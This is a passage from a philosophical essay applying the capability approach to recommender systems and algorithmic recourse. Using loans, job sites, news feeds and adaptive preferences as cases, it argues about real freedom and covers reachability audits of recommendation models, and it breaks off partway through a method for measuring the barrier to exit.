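Parikh gives the example of a new bus line, which is worth a lot to someone without a car and very little to someone with one. The value of the two extra routes in system A also depends on what else an applicant can do. Suppose that, while both applicants still want the loan, each values approval at 24, minus 1 for every month it takes, and values going without at 0. If Peter could qualify in two months through full-time work, his best result is 24 − 2 = 22 under either system, so he gains nothing from the extra routes. They raise Joan's best result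 from 0 to 24 − 16 = 8.

This measure counts only the best option, so having a choice adds nothing to Peter's score. It would also no longer rank A higher for Joan if we recalculated it with her new preferences, since approval would then be worth nothing to her. The capability standard distinguishes between the two systems only if the value of her options doesn't depend entirely on her current preferences.

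### Whether an unknown route counts

The verdict on Joan's case also assumes that she must know about a route to have it. The bank uses the same scoring rule under both systems, so if Joan repaid $4,000, it would approve her whichever list she had read. If her capabilities depend only on what would happen if she acted, she has the same capability set under A and B, and the capability standard no longer distinguishes between them.

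There are good reasons to count knowledge. On Pettit's analysis, which Robeyns uses to explain what capabilities are, real difficulties can burden a person's access to an option, and so can her own belief that the option is closed. Joan has good reason to believe this after reading B's list, since a bank that names one route seems to imply that there are no others. Robeyns also includes basic knowledge about health among the means that people need to be healthy, along with clean water and doctors. In Sen's notation, F contains only ways of using resources that a person can carry out. Joan might repay her debts for some other reason and qualify by luck, but she can't set out to get the loan by a route she has never heard of.

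But it seems better to ask how hard it would be for a person to find out about an option than whether she already knows about it. If complete ignorance of an option always removed it from a person's capability set, nobody would be free to do most of what the world offers. If Joan could learn about the other routes by phoning the bank, B has left her with a phone call to make. If the bank keeps its formula secret, she has no practical way to discover those routes, and B has effectively removed them from her capability set.

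Counting knowledge also affects how we judge long lists. A's third suggestion is no use to Joan, but it does her little harm, and the bank may not know about her mother. Twenty such suggestions could be worse than three. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien warn that too many options can overwhelm people, so adding one makes it harder to act on any of them and may even shrink a person's capability set. They think the best number varies from person to person and that researchers need to study this with real users.

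### Family duties and social norms

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's third objection is that preference satisfaction is too individualistic to take account of social constraints. The capability approach includes these constraints among the conversion factors.

Joan's duty to her mother is a constraint of this sort. She could physically take a full-time job and leave her mother alone all day. Her capability set may therefore include getting the loan while her mother goes without care, but it does not include working full-time while her mother is well looked after. Robeyns argues that a person is truly free not to provide care only if she can stop without unacceptable consequences, such as leaving the other person without proper care. By this standard, we can treat full-time work as unavailable to Joan, but only because we have judged the consequences unacceptable.

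Whether the route is closed also depends on other people. Robeyns credits the economist Kaushik Basu with the point that one person's options can depend on what others choose. Two spouses might each be able to hold a demanding job, but they cannot both do so if they have small children or a relative who needs a lot of care. Suppose Joan's brother could look after their mother instead, and the bank has refused him a loan too. System B would then advise both of them to work full-time, although only one of them could. A system that assesses applicants one at a time would not detect this conflict.

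Norms can restrict people without making anything impossible. Robeyns describes women in a patriarchal community where men aggressively insist that a woman's place is in the home. The nearest city has jobs for women, and these women are healthy enough to work and able to commute. Formally, they have the same opportunity as women from more liberal communities who already work there. But taking a job would require far more courage from them, and the consequences could be so severe that they have virtually no capability to work in the city.

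The preference standard can account for such constraints. If one of these women wants a job but is afraid to take it, her preference is unsatisfied, and a preference theorist can count that against the community. The standard is less useful when the constraint doesn't show in what people ask for. Women who expect trouble at home may never click on an advertisement for a job in the city. A recommender trained on clicks will then estimate that they aren't interested and stop showing them such jobs. A designer who used capabilities as the standard would have a reason to find out what was keeping them from applying.

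However, an adviser can do little about most of the obstacles the designer would find. Joan's problem might disappear if the town offered day care for her mother, or if the bank accepted a record of part-time work. Some researchers on fair recourse have proposed social changes like these, but Sullivan and Verreault-Julien doubt that they count as recommendations, because an individual applicant cannot carry them out. The capability standard can therefore show that social conditions prevent an applicant from following a recommendation, but someone else has to change those conditions.

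The standard also does not determine what would be fair. Advice to gain more work experience does not account for the fact that some groups do much more caring than others. An institution that knows this might try to give everyone the same real chance of a loan, or it might aim for equal approval rates. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think both aims can be stated in terms of capabilities and functionings, but they do not choose between the aims. They also mention theories on which people's burdens should reflect what they deserve. Under these theories, someone who spent his savings on surfing might have a weaker claim than Joan to an easy route to a loan.

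Their standard also covers only the person who receives the advice. If an applicant finds a trick that raises her score without making her more likely to repay, they see no reason to object on her behalf, since she can now do something she values. But the bank's other customers may pay for the bad loans. Parikh makes the general point with the example of teaching someone to pick locks, which expands what he can do but puts householders at risk. Anyone judging a whole system has to consider the capabilities of its users and of the other people it affects.

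### Recommenders for jobs and courses

Vineis and Tolomei (2026), in *From Engagement to Empowerment*, extend the capability approach from recourse to recommenders in general. They observe that recommenders increasingly influence who gets access to employment and education, yet most still aim for short-term engagement. Researchers have tried to make these systems fairer, more varied and more transparent, but often only one stage of the process at a time. Vineis and Tolomei think the capability approach can give this work a common purpose.

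To make the approach concrete enough for engineers, they match the components of a recommender to Sen's concepts. They conclude that current systems have structural and recursive gaps that limit people's real opportunities. They also want designers to involve users in the design process and stop relying on engagement as the measure of success.

The nurse whose foreign qualification isn't recognised shows how such a matching could work. The vacancies on a job site are resources, and the rules on qualifications are a social conversion factor. The jobs she could actually get belong to her capability set, and the job she takes is a functioning. A site that stores her clicks but not her qualifications has no data on the factor that matters most. If the site also learns from its own records, her clicks on jobs she cannot get can lead it to show her more of them, and she may never hear about a conversion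 course.

The argument also applies to job sites, with few changes, because a job seeker resembles a refused borrower. She has an aim that may take months to achieve, and other people's rules stand in her way. The site may also be her only practical way to learn about a vacancy. For the same reasons, the argument should apply to systems that recommend university courses or homes to rent.

*Open, to What End?* (2026) applies the capability approach to web search and shows why making a resource available may not be enough. It judges openness by what it enables people to do, such as criticise a search system, copy it or help to build it, and stresses that some people can do more of this than others. The same is true of feeds. When X published its ranking weights, everyone gained the same resource, but some readers misunderstood it. Most users would need a clear explanation before the published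 code gave them a real ability to tell why a post had appeared.

### Films, music and social media

A subscriber choosing a film for the evening isn't asking anyone for a decision, and her capability set already includes nearly every film the service could show her, including the bad ones. The requirement that made system A better than system B therefore does little to help the service choose which films to list.

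A bank can name all three routes to a loan, whereas any list of ten films has to omit nearly the whole catalogue. The subscriber can also search for a title, read reviews or ask a friend, while Joan can't look up a secret scoring rule. Leaving a film off the list arguably still limits the subscriber's freedom if she will otherwise never hear of it. But a recommender may also add to her capabilities, because a catalogue of thousands of unfamiliar films isn't much use to someone with ten minutes to choose one.

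The capability approach is more useful when applied to broader functionings than watching a particular film. Robeyns points out that some capabilities are trivial and others harmful, so anyone who uses the approach has to decide which ones matter. A man who can already watch two hundred clips of car crashes gains very little from being able to watch another, and much more from being able to stop watching, get enough sleep and see his friends.

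Ramachandran and Sgarro (2025), in *The capability approach and a critique of the design of digital spaces*, apply Sen's criticism of preference satisfaction to online platforms, which they say treat people's revealed preferences as their welfare. In a shorter essay, *It’s Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms* (2025), they consider a man scrolling endlessly through X and call his scrolling "an unfreedom in itself". They argue that personalisation keeps narrowing what he sees, and that he can't easily move to a rival platform because the people he wants to reach are all on X. Scrolling also takes time and energy he could have spent with people in person.

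Some of these complaints are more convincing than others. The difficulty of leaving clearly limits his capabilities, since an account on an empty network won't let him talk to his friends. The claim about narrowing is weaker, since recommendations can also make a person's choices more varied, as they did in the simulated online shop. Sgarro and Ramachandran give no measurements of how much scrolling displaces social life.

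A capability is a real freedom and not just a formal one, so a man who can close the app at any moment may still lack the real freedom to stop, odd as that sounds. Some people find stopping very hard, which may be why most participants in the screen-time experiment chose to limit themselves. A limit removes the option of scrolling past it, but it may also let a person use the app in the evening and still go to bed on time, which she couldn't manage before. On this view, a feed that lets users set firm limits gives them more real freedom than one that doesn't, even if both show the same posts.

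How far a platform should go beyond offering limits depends partly on the user. Robeyns reports that capability theorists agree on looking at small children's functionings, and not only their capabilities, since small children can't yet make such choices. A video app for four-year-olds should therefore be judged partly by whether the children get enough sleep. Adults also make systematic mistakes, but Robeyns thinks a capability theorist can, without contradiction, favour either protecting them or letting them make their own errors.

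### News

News is more like the loan case than films are, even though a reader usually isn't seeking a decision. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien give taking part in politics as one example of a capability, and people can't take part in something they have never heard of.

Suppose a council will hold a public meeting on Thursday about closing a bus route. A woman who depends on the bus never clicks on stories about the council, so a feed based on her clicks leaves the meeting out. She is formally free to attend, since the meeting is open to everyone. But she can't search for a meeting she doesn't know about, and by Friday it will be too late. A feed that included the story would have given her a real chance to speak, even if she had read it and decided to stay at home. Her preferences might be equally satisfied with or without the story, as with Joan's two lists.

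This argument supports showing people some news they wouldn't have clicked on, but not overwhelming them with it. Thousands of public meetings take place every week and few affect any particular reader, so an editor or designer still has to judge which stories would let her do something she has reason to value. X's algorithm showed people fewer posts from news organisations, which could have left them less able to take part in politics, but the experiment's results on political attitudes don't show whether it did. To find out, researchers would have to ask what people knew and what they could have done about it.

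Part of the case for a different standard in news rests on people's position as citizens. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* argues that people have a legitimate claim, as democratic citizens and not only as consumers, to have very large platforms respect their interests when optimising what they see. Sgarro and Ramachandran also distinguish citizens from customers. They criticise streaming and news sites as well as social media, but they think the capability approach works best as a positive programme for online public spaces. Their reason is that people in a democracy have a right to help decide how they interact with one another, whereas customers in a market economy generally have no right to decide what a company sells.

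That is a reason to be cautious about telling a film service which films to promote. It is a weaker reason against requiring a working search box and a way to turn off autoplay, since neither would stop anyone from watching what they like.

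## Whether capabilities are a steadier target than preferences

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien turned to capabilities partly because advice can change what a person wants, but it can also change what she is able to do. If a bank's letter makes evening classes sound so gruelling that Joan loses confidence in herself, she may no longer be capable of finishing them. It isn't clear, then, what the bank gains by judging its advice by her capabilities rather than by her preferences.

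### When recommendations change what people can do

A recommender can affect people's skills, habits and beliefs. Someone who follows a cooking app's suggestions for a year may learn to make dinner from whatever is in the fridge. A driver who always follows a navigation app may never learn the streets of her town. A reader who spends years watching short clips may no longer be able to get through a long article.

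*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) describes three ways technology affects capabilities. It can directly extend what people can do, as a bicycle does. It can change institutions, as when telemedicine cuts the cost of care but alters the relationship between patients and doctors. It can also change what people take a capability to be, as social media have done for affiliation by influencing how people think about personal relationships.

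That last effect is the biggest problem for anyone who wants a stable standard. Suppose a social network leads its users to think that having friends means having followers. If its designers then ask users whether it has helped them make friends, the answers will overstate how much the network has helped. Answers to a more concrete question, such as whether a user knows anyone who would drive her to hospital, are harder to distort.

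The best reply to the objection is that a change in capabilities can often be identified as a gain or a loss. Suppose the driver loses her ability to find her way around and gets nothing in return. She could once do everything she can do now and more, so she has lost something whether or not she minds. This is harder to say of a change in taste. If the true-crime listener preferred music in January and prefers true crime in December, the preference standard gives no reason to call the change progress or decline.

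This reply works when one capability set contains the other, as with Joan's sets under the bank's two lists, but not when people trade some options for others. The driver may have lost her knowledge of local streets but gained the confidence to drive in strange cities. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien give the example of someone who puts her resources into education. Her health may suffer, which may reduce her mobility, but she may become better able to take part in politics. Neither her old capability set nor her new one contains the other, so deciding whether she is better off requires comparing what she gained with what she lost.

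Whether a change of taste also changes the capability set depends on how a designer describes functionings. If "enjoying a concert" counts as a functioning, the listener had that capability in January, but by December she has lost it and gained the capability to enjoy true crime. Her capability set has then changed exactly as her taste did, and it is no clearer whether the change is for the better. The designer can avoid this by choosing a functioning that doesn't depend on the listener's current taste, such as finding and hearing music. That description is steadier, but it misses the loss to a listener who has become bored by all music and can still easily play any song.

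Capabilities do change, but the objection is much less damaging for loans and jobs than for entertainment. Advice that affects access to a loan usually makes the loan clearly easier or harder to get, and what counts as getting the loan doesn't depend on the applicant's tastes.

### Why freedom is not the number of options

Comparing capability sets that only partly overlap requires a rule to decide which gives more freedom. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) uses the example of Jill, a new graduate who wants to be a civil engineer, to show what such a rule has to capture. In one situation, engineering is the only career open to her. In another, she can choose among many attractive careers and picks engineering. An economist who looks only at the outcome will treat the two situations as equal, but Jill seems freer in the second.

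Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to work out what a ranking of menus by freedom must look like. They started from three axioms:

1. Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

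Together, these axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options, though each sounds reasonable on its own. By the first axiom, a menu with only a train and a menu with only a bus offer equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal when a bicycle is added to both, so {train, bicycle} equals {bus, bicycle}. The same reasoning makes {bus, bicycle} equal to {bus, boat}, so {train, bicycle} must also equal {bus, boat}. All menus of two options turn out equal this way, and the argument extends to larger menus. By the second axiom, {train, bicycle} offers more freedom than {train}. Adding a boat to both shows that {train, bicycle, boat} offers more than {train, boat}, so three options always offer more freedom than two.

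Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive, and *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) retells their example of why. By the three axioms, a traveller who can choose between a blue car and a red car is as free as one who can choose between a train and a red car. A bank that counted options this way could rate Joan as freer by listing "repay $4,000" and "repay $4,001" as separate routes.

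The third axiom is probably the problem, since a red car adds less to a menu that already has a blue one. Several economists have therefore tried to measure how different the options are. One proposal uses the distance between the two most dissimilar options on a menu. If the options are political opinions arranged from left to right, this measure gives people who may express only the two most extreme opinions as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Another proposal sorts options into groups of similar ones and counts the groups. It gives {blue train, red bus} the same freedom as {blue train, red wine}, because it ignores how dissimilar the groups are.

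Van Hees shows that even a more careful approach can contradict itself. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance between a menu and a new option is the distance to the closest option already on the menu. He keeps the first axiom and replaces the third with a rule based on distance. If two menus offer equal freedom, a new option adds more freedom to the menu it is further from. If one menu already offers more freedom and is at least as far from the new option, it still offers more after the option is added to both.

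The menus {1 week} and {4 weeks} give equal freedom. If a three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. If a two-week holiday is then added, it is one week from the nearest option in each menu, so {1, 2, 3} gives more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, {2, 4} gives more freedom than {1, 2}, because two weeks is further from four weeks than from one. The three-week holiday is then one week from the nearest option in each menu, so {2, 3, 4} gives more freedom than {1, 2, 3}. Each menu gives more freedom than the other, which is impossible.

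Van Hees gets a similar result when he measures distance to the most different option on the menu. He points to other theories that avoid the contradiction, and doesn't conclude that diversity is impossible to measure. But any such theory also needs someone to decide which differences matter, and that judgement already involves what people value. Travellers, for example, care whether they take a train or a car, but mostly don't care whether the car is red or blue.

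### Whether preferences come back

Sen's definition of the capability approach, which Robeyns quotes, refers to what a person "has reason to value". Robeyns treats this clause as a special case and proposes a more general definition without it. A sceptic may suspect that what a person has reason to value is just what she would prefer if she thought carefully. The capability approach would then be another version of the informed-preference theory.

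Preferences can come back into a measure of capabilities. Foster describes a common method that ranks a menu by the option the person most prefers. Like Parikh's measure, this method gives Jill's extra careers no value and brings back the moving-target problem.

Another method Foster discusses starts from several sets of preferences a person might turn out to have. A menu gives at least as much freedom as another if, under each set, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. If Jill might prefer either engineering or teaching by the time she has to choose, a menu with both careers gives her more freedom than one with engineering alone.

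We can apply these rules to two menus for the true-crime listener. The crime menu has three podcasts, and the mixed menu has her favourite of the three and a concert recording. In January she likes the concert more than any of the podcasts, but in December she prefers her favourite podcast to the concert.

| Rule for comparing the menus | Menu that gives more freedom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One menu must contain the other | No answer | Each has something the other lacks |
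| Number of options | Crime menu | It has three options and the mixed menu has two |
| Best option by her January taste | Mixed menu | Only this menu has the concert |
| Best option by her December taste | Neither | Both have her favourite podcast |
| Best option by both tastes | Mixed menu | It is better in January and no worse in December |

The last rule uses preferences but doesn't depend on which of them she has now. An app can move her from the January taste to the December one without changing the verdict on its menus. This rule also solves a problem with unanimity, which gave every possible version of Bob a veto over what a system does. Offering Bob a vaccine documentary can't make the best option on his menu worse, so his converted self has no grounds to object. (This assumes that he can easily ignore the documentary.)

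However, someone still has to say which preferences are possible. If the only possible preferences are the ones a person has now, the rule ranks menus by her favourite option on each. Foster shows that if every preference is possible, one menu beats another only if it contains everything on the other, so the rule can't rank most pairs of menus. Deciding which preferences are possible is harder when a recommender can give people entirely new tastes. The rule also counts conspiracy videos as a valuable option for Bob if he might come to want them. To exclude them, a designer would have to say that Bob has no good reason to value them, which is a judgement about value.

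The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability, which allows us to compare any two menus. But a recommender can change those probabilities, so the target moves with her preferences again. Suppose the listener values what she likes best at 10 and the alternative at 2, and let p be the probability that she will want music. With only the podcast on the menu, she can expect 2p + 10(1 − p). With the concert as well, she always gets 10, so keeping the concert available is worth 8p. This is 4 if she is equally likely to want music or crime, but only 0.4 if the app has made her 5% likely to want music. An app could therefore justify dropping music by citing a taste it had produced.

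Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's standard withstands this second objection, but designers can compare many menus only if they judge which options matter. That judgement need not follow what each user currently wants.

### Sour grapes

Sen's case for capabilities relies heavily on the example of people who have learned to want little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by Robeyns, traces the idea of adaptive preferences partly to the philosopher Jon Elster. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster uses the story to describe people who unconsciously reject desires they can't fulfil, to escape the discomfort of having them.

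Sen similarly writes that feasibility influences "what we dare to desire". If well-being were the satisfaction of desires, a hungry person could become better off by giving up hope of a proper meal. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the other best-known version of the capability approach, considers preferences adaptive when people don't want certain central capabilities because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

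These definitions cover different cases. A man who gives up on becoming a professional footballer and decides he never really liked the game has sour grapes in Elster's sense, but he may be doing very well. The philosopher Serene Khader would not call his preference adaptive. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and that we don't think the person would have formed in better conditions.

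A recommender that satisfies adaptive preferences can look excellent. A nurse whose foreign qualification isn't recognised might decide, after a year of rejections, that hospital work was never for her and look only at cleaning jobs. The job site adapts to this, shows her cleaning jobs and finds her one she says she is happy with. The site has done well by her current preferences, but judging it by her capabilities would still show that she can't work as a nurse, because her change of mind didn't get her qualification recognised.

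But Robeyns argues that adaptation causes two problems for capability theories too. The first is that it affects which options people choose. Suppose the site now adds a conversion course that the nurse could afford and complete, but she ignores it because she still believes that nursing is closed to her or that someone in her position shouldn't aim so high. A capability theorist normally respects an adult's decision not to use an option, and so may mistake her resignation for a free choice.

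Tania Burchardt found some evidence of this in a study of people born in Britain in 1970. Their social and economic background influenced what they aspired to. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. If Burchardt is right, giving two teenagers the same options doesn't remove the effects of an unequal childhood. Even if a careers website offered them the same courses, they might choose differently because of how they grew up.

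The other difficulty arises when people choose which capabilities matter. If a platform asked its users which capabilities the feed should protect, people who had never had political influence might leave political participation off the list. Asking everyone would be democratic, but the standard would then reflect the same low expectations.

Robeyns also warns against finding adaptive preferences everywhere. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the idea. Khader lists mistakes that observers make, and a designer could easily make them about the women who never click on jobs in the city. He might blame the women's mindset when they face real threats at home. He might overlook a sensible trade-off, since a job may not be worth a break with their families. Or he might fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike his own. He can't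 distinguish these cases from adaptation by looking at clicks alone.

For small projects, Khader and others recommend working out with the people concerned whether they want something to change. This would be hard on a platform with millions of users. Researchers with large datasets can instead check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender. A job site could compare how often different groups take up the same course, though this wouldn't show which individuals had adapted their preferences.

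The capability standard therefore deals well with adaptation when an option is missing, because the option still counts as missing even if the person is content without it. It works less well when an option is open but unused, because an auditor then has to know something about how the person came to turn it down.

### Who decides what is worth being able to do

If users' own choices are an unreliable guide to which capabilities matter, someone else may have to decide. That invites the charge of paternalism.

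Nussbaum answers with a fixed list of central capabilities. According to Ratti and Graves, she names ten, considers each so important that a life without it would not be worthy of human dignity, and holds governments responsible for bringing every citizen up to a minimum level of each.

*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) shows how Nussbaum's list of capabilities might apply to automated decisions. An opaque decision may damage a person's capability for practical reason, and a decision she can't contest may damage her control over her environment. An auditor could use these two entries to criticise a bank that keeps its scoring rule secret, even if its customers had stopped expecting an explanation. But the entries are too general to determine how much music a podcast app should offer.

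Sen has repeatedly refused to endorse a list of capabilities. He wants the people concerned to decide which ones matter through public discussion, so that the choice can vary with place and purpose. The same paper notes that the discussion may not produce an agreed set. Critics can then complain that the approach is impractical and that nobody can check whether an institution has met its standard. This problem would be acute for a global platform, because its users belong to many different publics.

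According to *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, the economist Robert Sugden objects to both positions because they may lead society or theorists to judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. The article replies that this criticism succeeds only against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, one that Sen would reject because it leaves too little room for liberty. It also argues that Nussbaum follows John Stuart Mill in letting people act on any desire as long as they don't harm others.

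Sugden instead values opportunity without judging what is worth wanting, an approach he introduced in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he imagines going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and seeing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty and buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have seen them but not bought any. Sugden grants that his preference was unstable and that the display influenced it, but he still values being able to get what he wants when he wants it.

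He develops the idea with the example of Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and may later sell it back for £9. When unhappy, Joe likes risks and thinks the ticket is worth more than £11. When happy, he thinks it is worth less than £9. Joe starts out unhappy and buys the ticket. There is an even chance that he will then be happy, sell it and lose £2 for nothing.

Sugden assigns each outcome a value for happy Joe and a value for unhappy Joe. Having no ticket is worth 0 to both, and buying a ticket and then selling it is worth −1 to both. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 to unhappy Joe and −2 to happy Joe. This gives the following expected values.

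| Judged by | Free to buy and sell | Not allowed to sell | Not allowed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy Joe | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Happy Joe | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal weight to both | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever weights we give the two moods, one of the restrictions comes out better than full freedom. So if we used a weighted average of Joe's selves, as Pettigrew recommends for choosing between careers, we would take away one of his options. Sugden thinks this misdescribes Joe, who is one person throughout. He wanted to buy and bought, then wanted to sell and sold. If Joe values doing what he wants at the time, he can look back on both decisions as his own and be glad that nobody stopped him.

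This is the steadiest of the standards, because it doesn't matter which preferences Joe has or whether they are consistent. But it is steady partly because it gives a designer so little to criticise. If every piece of music is still easy to find, the listener has all the opportunities she had in January, no matter how the app has changed her taste. The comparison between a feed and a shop is also imperfect, because the cans are on the same shelf for every customer, whereas a feed can adapt to each person's weaknesses.

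Sugden's view has particular trouble with people who want to limit themselves, because his formal account gives no value to the opportunity to restrict one's own future choices. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to his critic Christian Schubert, he accepts that some people want outside help against impulses to use addictive products, and that his criterion may need changing for them, but he considers such cases exceptional. He may be right about groceries, but the limits people chose in the screen-time experiment make this less clear for phones. Sugden also observes that a market that sells people ways to bind themselves will tend to sell them ways to escape. The capability approach deals with these users more easily because it can count self-imposed limits as adding to their freedom.

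A capability theorist can partly answer the charge of paternalism, since readers can still ignore the local news that a feed keeps available. But someone still has to decide that local news deserves protection and car crashes don't. Sugden avoids that decision only by giving up most of the grounds for calling one feed better than another.

Neither standard fully captures what happened to Bob. Foster distinguishes how many opportunities a person has from how she comes to choose among them. In Foster's example, others could corrupt Jill's choice of career by removing engineering from her options, putting pressure on her preferences, or making the choice for her. A feed can do something similar by leaving items out, changing what a viewer likes, or playing the next video before she has decided. A record of Bob's options would show the missing items, but not that false videos had made him a conspiracy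 theorist if everything else in the catalogue remained available.

One could object that Bob's ability to reason about what to watch may have suffered, since practical reason is on Nussbaum's list. Sen would treat the way Bob was led to his beliefs as an aspect of freedom that matters separately from his opportunities. On either view, to judge whether it had wronged Bob, a platform would need to find out how he came to his beliefs as well as what he could still have watched.

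## How to measure real freedom in a recommender

The recommender's mathematics partly determines what Bob could still have watched. A catalogue may contain a documentary that the model would never recommend to him, whatever he clicked on or rated.

### Which items a person can reach

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, proposed a way to measure this, which they call reachability. An item is reachable for a user if she could get the recommender to show it to her by changing her own ratings in some permitted way. To find out, an auditor solves this problem:

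find the ratings r that minimise cost(r; r₀)

such that the item is in π(r) and r ∈ M.

Here r₀ is the user's present ratings, π(r) is the list the system would show someone with ratings r, and M contains every set of ratings she could produce. The problem has the same form as finding the easiest change that would reverse a loan refusal, and Dean and colleagues took the idea from research on recourse. A user's recourse is the percentage of items she hasn't seen that she can reach. A catalogue's availability is the percentage of its items that at least one user can reach.

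An item can become unreachable without anybody intending it. Matrix factorisation predicts a rating by multiplying each number describing a viewer by the film's matching number and adding the results. Suppose, for example, that there are only two numbers, for action and romance, and three films: an action film (4, 0), a romance (0, 4) and a romantic thriller (2, 2).

| Viewer's taste (action, romance) | Action film | Romance | Romantic thriller |
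|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The romantic thriller's score is always halfway between the other two films' scores, so it can tie for first place but never win. A service that recommends only the top film can therefore recommend it only in a tie, even to a viewer who would enjoy it most. If the service shows two films, the romantic thriller always makes the list unless all three tie. It can also win once the viewer has seen one of the others, if the service leaves out films she has watched.

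Dean and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we plot all the items as points and stretch a rubber band around them, a system that recommends one item at a time can only recommend the items at the band's corners.

They tested models trained on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. When the model described each film with 16 numbers, their test confirmed that about 60% of films were available to viewers who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, it confirmed about 99%. The test can miss some available films, so these figures are minimums. The films that failed the test tended to have fewer ratings and lower averages, and films that are never recommended are unlikely to collect more ratings.

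These are old results for fairly simple models, but one of the reasons behind them still matters. A film that is available to somebody may be out of reach for a particular viewer, and she may need to change more ratings to reach it under a larger model. She can certainly reach every available film if she can change as many suitably varied ratings as the model has numbers per film, which is 16 for the smallest model and 512 for the largest. The average member in the data had rated about 140 films, so viewers with short histories had more recourse under the simpler models.

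Reachability also counts rating changes that nobody would sincerely make. For example, a viewer might be recommended a documentary only if she gives one star to thrillers she loves. The cost term can reflect this, since Dean and colleagues base it on how far the new ratings are from her real or predicted ones. But she would still have to know which ratings to change, and the calculation doesn't account for whether she does.

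### Chance and control

Many recommenders choose partly at random, so an item may appear even if the user can't do anything to bring it up. In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) therefore measure how high a user could raise the probability that an item is recommended. They also calculate the lift, which is that highest probability divided by the probability if the user does nothing special.

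Suppose a service has 1,001 films that a viewer hasn't seen. It shows her the top-scoring film 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the remaining 1,000.

- If she can raise a film to the top, its highest probability is 90%. Before she acts, it has a 0.1/1,000 = 0.01% chance, so the lift is 9,000.
- If she can't raise a film to the top, its probability stays at 0.01% whatever she does, so the lift is 1.

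A random service would give every film about a 0.1% chance and a lift of 1. The user could be shown any film but would have no influence over which ones she saw. An auditor measuring freedom therefore needs both the probability and the lift. The lift alone can also mislead, because a huge lift may come mostly from a tiny starting probability.

Curmei and colleagues used a million MovieLens ratings to compare matrix factorisation with a method that recommends films similar to those a viewer has rated highly. Under both, films with higher average ratings were much more likely to be recommended, with correlations of 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the similarity method. The researchers then calculated what would happen if viewers did everything they could to get each film recommended. The correlation fell to 0.57 under matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 under the similarity method,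 so viewers using the similarity method could do very little to get a poorly rated film recommended.

Under the similarity method, viewers also gained little by rating the films the system was about to recommend, because those films were too alike. The true-crime listener would have the same problem if an app worked this way. She couldn't show that she wants music by rating ten more crime podcasts, and changing her old ratings would probably work better.

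Curmei and colleagues prove that accurate predictions do not generally require some items to be unreachable. In the example above, we could give the romantic thriller a third number of 2.83 and the other two films a third number of 0. If every viewer's own third number starts at 0, all the predicted ratings stay the same. But a viewer's later ratings can now raise her third number, and raising it to 0.5 adds 1.4 to the romantic thriller's score and nothing to the others. The proof assumes that she can rate enough varied items and that ratings have no upper or lower limit, unlike those on a five-star scale.

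### Longer audits and longer pipelines

Both methods apply to a single round of recommendations. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to several rounds, in which each rating affects what the user can rate next. It also covers what a user would see now if she had rated past items differently.

Their example is someone whose feed is full of cat videos. If disliking some of them earlier would have given her a more varied feed, her own choices explain the result, and she had control over it. If she starts watching dog videos and still gets only cat videos, she lacks control now. A third measure, stability, concerns how much another user's ratings can change her recommendations. Sellers on shopping sites sometimes exploit this kind of influence by listing the same product many times.

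Sharma and colleagues found, again on MovieLens data, that matrix factorisation gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network but left them more exposed to other people's ratings. Users could reach more over five rounds than over one. Randomness made a large difference too. When selection was nearly deterministic, changing five past ratings raised some films' chances about a thousandfold, whereas with more randomness the increase was tenfold at best and usually far smaller. (The paper's conclusion describes the effect of randomness the other way round from these results.)

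All these calculations concern the model that scores items, but large recommenders discard most of the catalogue before scoring begins. *FunnelAudit* (2026) examines why one such multi-stage system, built on MovieLens data, left *Mary Poppins* out of a viewer's top ten. Switching off one of the routes by which films enter the pipeline made no difference on its own, but combining it with another change brought the film in. An auditor who tested one component at a time would have wrongly concluded that this route played no part. The audit changes the system rather than the viewer's behaviour, so it shows how engineers could have got the film into her top ten, but not how she could have done so herself.

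### How hard it is to leave a taste behind

A user may need weeks of effort to reach different items. In 2019, Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure of this effort called the barrier to exit. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

The calculation needs only ratings, dates and book categories:

1. For each period, multiply the stars a reader gave each book by how well the book fits a category such as crime, and add up the results. This is her score for the category.
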